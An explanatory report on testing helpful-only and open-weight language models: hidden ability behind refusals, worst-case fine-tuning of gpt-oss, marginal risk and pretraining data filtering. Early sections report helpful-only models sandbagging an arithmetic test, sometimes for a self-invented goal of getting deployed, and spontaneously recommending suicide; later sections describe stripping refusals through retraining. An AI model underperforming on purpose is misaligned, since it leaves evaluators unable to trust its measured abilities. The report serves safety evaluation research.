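The remaining sandbagging was worst in the helpful-only models with the most consistent character. These models very rarely expressed regret and mostly described themselves as intended, but they underperformed on the arithmetic test significantly more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only versions. Occasionally they did so when nobody had given them a goal, and their reasoning referred to one they had made up, such as getting deployed. A developer who judged a helpful-only model by how willing and coherent it seemed in conversation might choose the one least suited to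 measuring ability.

The researchers also looked for reluctance that didn't show in the text. They measured internal signals associated with emotions in their versions of one Qwen model, using pairs of requests that were identical except that one included a sentence revealing a harmful purpose. Signals for guilt and desperation were stronger when the model answered the harmful request, but they were generally weaker than signals for positive states such as calm. The researchers concluded that the training probably wasn't hiding strong negative emotions. The comparison with calm is only rough, because the raw values depended heavily on which layer they measured.

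OpenAI had seen a milder version of the problem a year earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave 44 prompts to a helpful-only GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By this definition, 7% of the model's replies were misaligned.

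The bad replies fell into a few narrow areas. In about half of them, a user had asked a harmless question about a personal problem and the model recommended suicide. Most of the others contained reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unprompted insults. OpenAI had trained this model to provide such content on request, and the model had apparently begun to offer it without being asked. It showed no general misalignment across the other prompts.

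Later training could make this misalignment worse. It rose to as much as three times its original level, mostly in the same narrow areas, when Wang and colleagues trained the model further on harmless material written by people or on examples of cheating in programming tasks. The harmless control in the 2026 study may have given a different result because it began with ordinary models, whereas this experiment began with one that already had a fault. Harmless data may do little to a well-behaved model but still amplify a problem that training for compliance has introduced. Wang and colleagues didn't know whether the effect was specific to their model.

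### Refusals that nobody taught

Some models may never have had a version without refusals, though the idea of "the original model minus refusals" assumes one. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained open-weight models that had only been pretrained to follow instructions, using only harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some of them often refused harmful requests, even though the mathematics conversations contained no refusals.

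This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding about pretrained Qwen models, which they attribute to examples in the pretraining data. The web now contains many conversations with chatbots, including refusals. A model trained on them may learn that refusing is part of what an assistant does, in which case training it to act like an assistant would also make it refuse.

OLMo-3 fits this account less well, since Reblitz-Richardson found little in the pretrained model that resembled the finished model's refusal pattern. Both results can be right, because only some pretrained models refused in the 2026 study, and the models' pretraining data probably differed. A model might also first refuse using a different internal pattern from the one it ends up with.

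In some models, refusal training seems to strengthen and direct a tendency to refuse that began in pretraining, so leaving out that training won't reliably produce a model that complies. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini, trained without safety data, still refused requests on some subjects, although it was often easier to jailbreak on those subjects than the ordinary model.

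A developer can't get a neutral model by going back to an earlier stage of training. In one study, training pretrained models to comply with harmful requests often made them more misaligned than ordinary, safety-trained models given the same training. The safety training seems to limit the side effects. A helpful-only version made from the finished model may therefore match the released product more closely than one made from a pretrained model, though the study didn't test how well either version preserves the model's abilities.

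### How far the scores carry over

A helpful-only model's scores on hazardous tasks can be misleadingly low, either because the model still refuses some tasks or because it performs below its ability. Even when it performs at its full ability, it can have worse judgment than the ordinary model. Testers need different checks for these problems.

Reluctance is difficult to detect because hazardous tasks trigger it. In the running example, the ordinary model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Suppose the helpful-only version also solves 30 of those 60, and so looks like a fair substitute. It could solve 24 of the 40 refused tasks, but it holds back on a quarter of those 24 and solves only 18. The tester would estimate the model's ability at 48%, when it is 54%. The tester can't find the missing 6 points by comparing the two versions on the 60 shared tasks, because the helpful-only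 version doesn't hold back on any of them.

Anthropic found signs of reluctance in its June tests of Claude Mythos 5. A language model graded 2,440 transcripts, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version working on biology tasks, and a researcher read the nine it flagged. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to try properly. In two, it wrote that it didn't intend to push one part of the task too far because of the potential harm. In the ninth, a model decided against gaming a benchmark.

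The eight cases of reluctance make up about 0.5% of the biology transcripts, but a grader reading transcripts can find only reluctance that the model puts into words. Anthropic also could not tell whether the two half-hearted answers were worse than usual. Pushing harder on that part of the task tends to worsen the rest, and models make similar compromises just to finish the task.

Anthropic thinks the helpful-only model's doubts probably had little effect on the company's conclusions. In the cases Anthropic saw, those doubts didn't seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work. The model also tended to point out the limits of its answers, so a human expert working with it would probably notice any hesitation and overcome it. Several of the most important tests used harmless tasks, which give the model no reason to hold back.

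The argument about human experts doesn't apply to automated tests, because nobody presses the model for a better answer. But those tests mostly concerned the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, which the company already treats Mythos 5 as having reached, so hidden ability there would not change the safeguards. For the higher threshold, which Anthropic judged the model had not crossed, the harmless tasks are better evidence against hidden ability.

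Anthropic also ran a lighter version of its usual behavioural audit on the helpful-only Mythos 5, with about 1,450 investigations. It found few significant changes, and the model still very rarely did anything misaligned on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, because it cooperated with misuse even when it recognised that an AI shouldn't. This resembles the regret seen in Jinx and Sonnet 4.5, but Mythos 5 did not show Jinx's wild misalignment. A helpful-only model can therefore keep most of the original's behaviour.

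Changes in judgment are a bigger concern for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic thinks the model's errors in biology testing may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Anthropic considers the model to fall short of the higher threshold partly because it is poorly calibrated and tends to accept the user's framing. If training the model to comply made either weakness worse, some of the evidence that the released model is safe enough comes from a weakness that is milder in that model.

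The scores are at least consistent with this. Biology experts who had tried both models rated the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 as equal to or worse than Mythos 5, while the final Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than Mythos 5 on several measures in automated tests. However, the experts had mostly used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 as well, so side effects could explain the pattern only if they were worse in the newer model. The two sets of tests also measure different skills, and the experts had an earlier snapshot.

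Some evidence also points against a general loss of judgment. Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the red teaming for the first time, said that the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Anthropic concludes that the results are still relevant because the ordinary Mythos 5.1 has similar weaknesses, but that the problem modestly lowers its confidence. That seems reasonable for a model with several weaknesses, but it would be harder to defend if a future model fell short of the threshold only on judgment.

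Side effects can also distort comparisons between models. In simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic found a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 slightly less capable than a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The ordinary models may differ in the same way, but the gap could also arise if training for compliance damaged Opus 5.5 slightly more than Mythos 5.1.

In June, Anthropic said that it had not directly compared the performance of the helpful-only and final versions of Mythos 5, though it expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. Researchers could partly test this by giving both versions the same difficult but harmless scientific problems and asking experts to rate the plans and count the errors, without telling them which version wrote each plan. Anthropic already has a suitable exercise, in which biologists use the model to plan how to protect a crop from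 a hypothetical disease.

This would measure any change in judgment but would miss reluctance that appears only on hazardous tasks. To find it, a developer could make two helpful-only versions in different ways and run those tasks on both. If one did clearly better, the other's score was too low. If the scores agreed, they would be easier to trust, unless both versions had kept the same reluctance.

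## Open-weight models and the worst-case estimate

Normally, only Anthropic and a few outside testers have access to a helpful-only version of Claude. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make a similar version and then train it further in any field. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer therefore needs to estimate what the model could do after other people modify it.

### What changes after a download

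Most of the safeguards described so far work only while the provider runs the model. A company can screen conversations, switch to a fallback or ban a user only on its own servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the loss of control over a released model as permanent, because people can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but people can often undo it with little effort, although the effort varies and isn't always clear, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

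The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Fable 5 went offline after the trouble over a jailbreak in June 2026 and came back with a new classifier. If its weights had been open, copies of the original would still be in use.

The same permanence is part of the appeal for honest users. They can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the parameters. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, needed it to impair a model's refusals.

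A refusal rate measured on the released version helps predict what ordinary users will get, since most of them probably never alter the model, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will get. Removing the refusals sets r to zero in the earlier formula, so the attacker gets the model's full ability C, and further training might raise C itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers of earlier open-weight models for mostly estimating possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused.

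### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues' study provides the fullest published estimate of the worst case for an open-weight release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers altered a near-final copy of the larger model as they thought an attacker might, then tested its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers', but their scenario leaves out a state or company that could build its own model.

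The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High. In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The researchers mainly compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the ordinary one. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

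The study covers both how much ability the model's refusals hid and how much an attacker could add by training the model in a dangerous field, two questions that are easy to confuse.

| | Removing refusals | Further specialised training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One test rose from zero; the others had few refusals to remove | Better scores on many tests, but still below experts at debugging laboratory protocols |
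| Cybersecurity | No effect, because the released model never refused | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |

The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. Human experts score about 20% on these questions, and the model beat them once its refusals were removed and the biology training was added. Taken at face value, the released model's score would have placed its knowledge below a novice's.

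Removing refusals brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% and preserved scores on general tests, including GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. This supports the view that refusal training leaves most knowledge in place, here in a model with 117 billion parameters, much bigger than those in most of the studies described earlier.

The other biology tests mostly used harmless questions as stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment. The released model rarely refused these, so removing refusals could reveal little extra ability. Specialised training helped on these tests, though Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

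The strengthened model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The paper's summary says that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which fits the internal results better than the external ones. But SecureBio also did red teaming and set longer tasks, and found the strengthened model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

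In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain together the steps of an attack, no model succeeded without hints. Many of the failures had little to do with security, as when the strengthened model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Practice at security puzzles didn't fix these habits, which is unsurprising because the model had already had a lot of general training in carrying out tasks.

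Some evidence suggests that these scores are close to an upper bound. On two biology tests, letting many copies of the model vote on each answer made no difference, and in cybersecurity the other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points. However, the chance of solving a professional-level security challenge kept rising with the number of attempts. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

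Wallace and colleagues say the true ceiling could be higher because their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were basic, and an attacker might restore some of the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. OpenAI also had to get the estimate right before release, because it can't recall the model and people will keep building better tools for it.

### METR's review

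OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's published account of its review shows what an outsider could and couldn't check.

METR's review was narrow. It didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It gave its advice before the main experiments on gpt-oss, and the preliminary results it received came from applying the same kind of training to a different model, o4-mini.

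METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Three of the six concerned the biology tests and their training data. First, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and retested all the models. Second, METR asked for training examples more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set. Third, METR asked for the criteria that put a model in the High category.

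ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Much of the case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seemed to depend on that one test. OpenAI later added a benchmark of protocol errors that experts wrote from their own laboratory work, and both models fell short of the experts on that as well. This strengthens the case, although the two benchmarks measure much the same skill.

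METR also asked OpenAI to say which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published separate results for a version with only its refusals removed. Readers needed these results to tell the two questions in the table apart. The remaining urgent requests were for a clearer description of the attacker's resources and for graphs of how scores change with computing time. OpenAI supplied the description, but a graph for only one of the evaluations.

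The request about criteria was the one OpenAI didn't fully meet. It first replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it has internal thresholds for biology that it registered in advance. It hasn't published the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and this one as partly addressed. (The totals differ slightly. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of METR's 17, while METR's own table adds up to eight.)

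The review therefore adds more credibility to the scores than to the verdict. An outsider can see that the strengthened gpt-oss did about as well as o3 or somewhat worse, but can't check how far either model is from the High threshold.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI also argued for releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that it would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing technology allows. Wallace and colleagues call this "differential harm" and say they gave it more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little once an open-weight model is out.

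Test scores can stand in for harm in a simple version of the calculation. Let W be a model's score in the worst case, after an attacker has removed its refusals and trained it further. The margin is then

M = W(new) − W(best existing)

The researchers measured the first term for gpt-oss but not the second. They used jailbreaks to get past the rival models' refusals on one test but didn't train those models further, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. Suppose the strengthened gpt-oss scores 50 and the best rival, as released, scores 47, an apparent margin of 3 points. If the same training would have raised the rival to 52, gpt-oss adds nothing to what people could already do with the rival.

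This error makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was compared with existing open-weight models, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case for release. It also means that the open-weight models already released were probably more dangerous than their scores indicated.

The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on when it was measured. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model it could test at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the strengthened gpt-oss in biology. Their release lowered the marginal risk within weeks, without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

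The argument for accepting a release with a small margin is that if an attacker can download an equally good model today, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful tool. Uren (2026) applies much the same reasoning to closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that there is little point in debating who may use Anthropic's Mythos if freely available models can do similar things.

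The reasoning holds only if the existing model is an equal substitute, and similar benchmark scores don't guarantee that. Wallace and colleagues mention that models can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and in how often they make things up. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so it can run on hardware that couldn't handle a much larger model with the same scores. Models also differ in cost. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

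A more serious objection is that small steps add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 45 on some test, a model that scores 60 would be dangerous, and developers consider a release acceptable if it scores at most 4 points higher than the best existing model. After four releases that each gain 4 points, the best score is 61. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed very little, because each new model becomes the baseline for judging the next.

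Wallace and colleagues accept this objection and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. An absolute limit at 60 would stop the fourth release in the example if every developer observed it. If one doesn't, the others can again point to an equally dangerous model that already exists. Their marginal argument may even be correct, because withholding a fifth model wouldn't undo the fourth. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable way to judge what a single release changes, but it works poorly as a rule for the whole industry.

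*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reaches a more modest conclusion in its conference version. In August 2025, the abstract said that the findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 listing from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the paper instead concludes that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This conclusion covers only the harm added by the release and leaves open how dangerous open-weight models already were.

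### The gap in 2026

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now more than a year old, and the results don't cover today's open-weight models. People often describe how capable these models are by how long ago a closed model reached the same level.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. He took an open-weight model's score, found the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat it, and counted the days since that model's release. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

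| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

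The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group collects its findings. GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These figures depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Its lag grows by a day every day, and the overall gap shrinks only when someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were public, so the estimate may already be too long. Raschka's comparison also includes only closed models available to the public, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

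The choice of test matters even more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. In the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, both far behind Fable 5.2 at 72.6.

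Amazon wrote the private test, so its model's lead over Kimi there is weak evidence. Amazon's authorship is less likely to explain the gap between both models and Fable. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see. If so, public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models would trail the frontier on a long, unfamiliar job such as breaking into a network.

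The lag is the time security teams have to prepare. AISI's tests in 2025 put it at 6 to 10 months for cyber abilities, so it had shortened by July. Since then, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. About five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted users only, anyone could download a model that matched it on those tests. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

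### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

For models released in 2026, the closest counterparts to OpenAI's study come from governments and nonprofits, which have mostly tested the models without retraining them. Retraining to remove refusals may matter less than it seems, because some leading open-weight models hardly refuse. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly ones about working out how a compiled program functions, but AISI could still measure its ability.

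GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that the model's safeguards don't stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison. If a model never refuses, its score already matches what a helpful-only version would get, apart from any sandbagging. The worst case is therefore easier to estimate for a weakly guarded model than for a cautious one like gpt-oss.

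These tests didn't measure how much further training could add. AISI says it made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, and so probably underestimated them slightly. Specialised cyber training added little to gpt-oss, which gives some support to the view that the underestimate is slight. But that was a single model, and it failed for reasons that today's models may have partly overcome. In 2025, no model in OpenAI's study completed a simulated network without hints. A year later, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 did in a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results aren't directly comparable because the networks were different. Still, a model that can already sustain a long attack might gain more from specialist training than one that keeps giving up.

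Abilities also vary between open-weight models released within weeks of each other. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, though still well below the strongest closed American models. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A few months later, its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. A worst-case estimate for one version may therefore be badly out of date for the next.

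Biology has had less public testing of this kind, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. Yet OpenAI came closest to its own limit in biology. By July 2025, before gpt-oss came out, it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. More than 16 months have passed since then, longer than any of the lags measured above. Progress in biology may not follow general ability, but a developer releasing a leading open-weight model today can't assume that the model would stay below High after an attacker retrained it. If the retrained model reached High, the developer would have to rely on marginal risk alone, comparing its model with others that may never have had a worst-case test.

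## Withholding knowledge instead of training refusal

A developer who can't control what people do with a downloaded model can try to limit what the model learns. Refusal training conceals an ability, so people who undo the training get the ability back. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data to try to stop the model from acquiring the ability at all.

In the earlier formula, refusal training raises r, the share of tasks the model refuses, while filtering is supposed to lower b, its success rate on those tasks. In the running example, the model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and scores 30%, or 54% after someone removes its refusals. Suppose the developer filters the data instead of training refusals, and the model still solves 30 of the other 60 tasks but only 10 of those 40. It scores 40% as released and has no refusals to remove. The filtered model looks more dangerous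 if we compare the released versions, but it is less capable after an attacker tries to remove refusals from both, scoring 40% compared with 54%.

The case for filtering early is that developers struggle to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). But some attempts at filtering have lowered ability much more than others.

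### Two partial cuts

OpenAI screened the pretraining data for gpt-oss for hazardous biosecurity text, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data the company hadn't cut in this way. The two models get similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics, so if the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology. The researchers also trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

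They concluded that filtering hadn't produced easy gains. They also suggested that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since having less of it had made so little difference. That is somewhat reassuring, but the difference they identify between the two models' data is that one had half as much biology text. The comparison doesn't show what the separate filter for hazardous text achieved, or what an attacker could gain by putting that text back.

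Moonshot ran a cleaner comparison in October 2026, because it tested versions of the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without the security training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up its post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

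In Moonshot's in-house test, a model must write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, given the source code and a short hint. The version whose hacking skills had not been cut solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

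The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. The extra training raised the hacking score by 57 points with the security material included and by 48 points without it, so about five sixths of the gain didn't depend on that material. Most of the gain presumably came from the model getting better at long coding jobs generally.

Allowing three attempts probably makes the cut look smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, and K3's would have been about 13%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they don't change the overall comparison much.

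Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), which is a more modest aim than making the model bad at hacking. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and by that standard the cut had some effect. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 5 points above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, instead of about 5 points below. But the released model, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported as available for download in early November, still solves four in five of these tasks and matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

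### Removing a whole topic

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of much smaller models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats.

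Their strict filter dropped everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase with more instructional and specialised text. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and dropped 4.96% of that phase's documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

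The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version and showed no measurable loss on subjects outside biology. The filter was less effective on the ordinary multiple-choice version.

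The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

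This is a much better result than OpenAI's or Moonshot's, but the attack was small next to what a rich attacker could afford, such as the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, who had a budget of at least a million dollars. The added text was less than 0.1% of each model's original training data, and a run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models were also weak by the standards of 2025, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold a conversation or use tools. The test questions measured what the models could recall, so the study doesn't show how filtering would affect an agent that plans experiments.

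The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, thinking that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. If so, some of the apparent return of knowledge in such tests may be better guessing.

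### Why the results differ

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro | *Deep Ignorance* models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 billion | About 3 trillion | 6.9 billion |
| What developers cut | About half of several biology datasets, plus hazardous text | Security material used after pretraining | 8–9% of all documents |
| What the tests mainly measured | Biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Writing exploits | Recall of specialised facts |
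| Effect of the cut | None visible from the halving | 90.5% to 81% | Down to chance on the harder test |

The amount removed probably explains a good deal. If a fact appears in 20 documents, halving the data leaves about 10, which may well be enough for the model to learn it. A filter that catches 98% leaves fewer than one on average. Halving therefore mostly removes repetition, and a filter has to catch nearly all the documents containing a fact before the fact starts to disappear.

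Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, and those that learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering of the training data. A model that can learn a fact from one mention needs an almost perfect filter. The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, and nobody has published an equally thorough test at that size.

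How well filtering works also depends on whether a skill consists mostly of rare facts or of general reasoning. A model can't deduce an obscure experimental result that is missing from its training data, but one that understands programs well can find flaws in them without having read much about attacks. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for very narrow scientific topics. They treat hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on the same abilities.

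Moonshot's result doesn't settle that question, because the company made its cut after pretraining. K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had already learned about security, and better general training may have helped the model use it. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to filter out security material from the start of pretraining and then give the model the same coding practice. That experiment would be expensive for a model of this size.

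The last difference is whether the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. gpt-oss could search the web in many of its biology tests, which would have made up for some gaps in its training data.

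O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous facts, a person can find them too, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the passage. It is less convincing for someone who finds twenty technical papers and can't tell which ones matter or how to apply them. A model that can work this out for a novice is useful even if it has memorised none of the papers.

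A filtered model therefore has at least two values of b, one from memory and a higher one when it has documents or a browser. A low score from memory may reflect real inability, unlike a score lowered by refusals. But the memory score is a poor estimate of the capability ceiling unless the tester also runs the tasks with search tools and after further training.

### Safety measures during pretraining

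Developers can also rewrite harmful text during pretraining instead of deleting it. The idea is that a model trained on text that describes something dangerous and explains why it is dangerous will handle requests about it better than a model trained without any text about it.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to start doing this. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, combining several measures. They rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts and add context about the risks, and they turned the worst passages into conversations in which the model refuses. For some models, they also tagged harmful text with a special marker. With a method they call SafeBeam, software can then check how likely the marker is to come next as the model writes an answer, and drop the drafts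 where it is likely.

The researchers started these measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until the measures began, the models learned only from text the researchers considered safe, so a model that never got them learned from filtered data throughout, much like the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining. The models that had seen only safe text were the least safe, as they most often continued a harmful prompt in a harmful way. This can still be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because Sam and colleagues counted harmful replies, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. A model that has never read about a danger may fail to recognise a dangerous request and go along with it, but have little useful to say. In the formula, filtering lowered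 b in one study and seems to have lowered r in the other.

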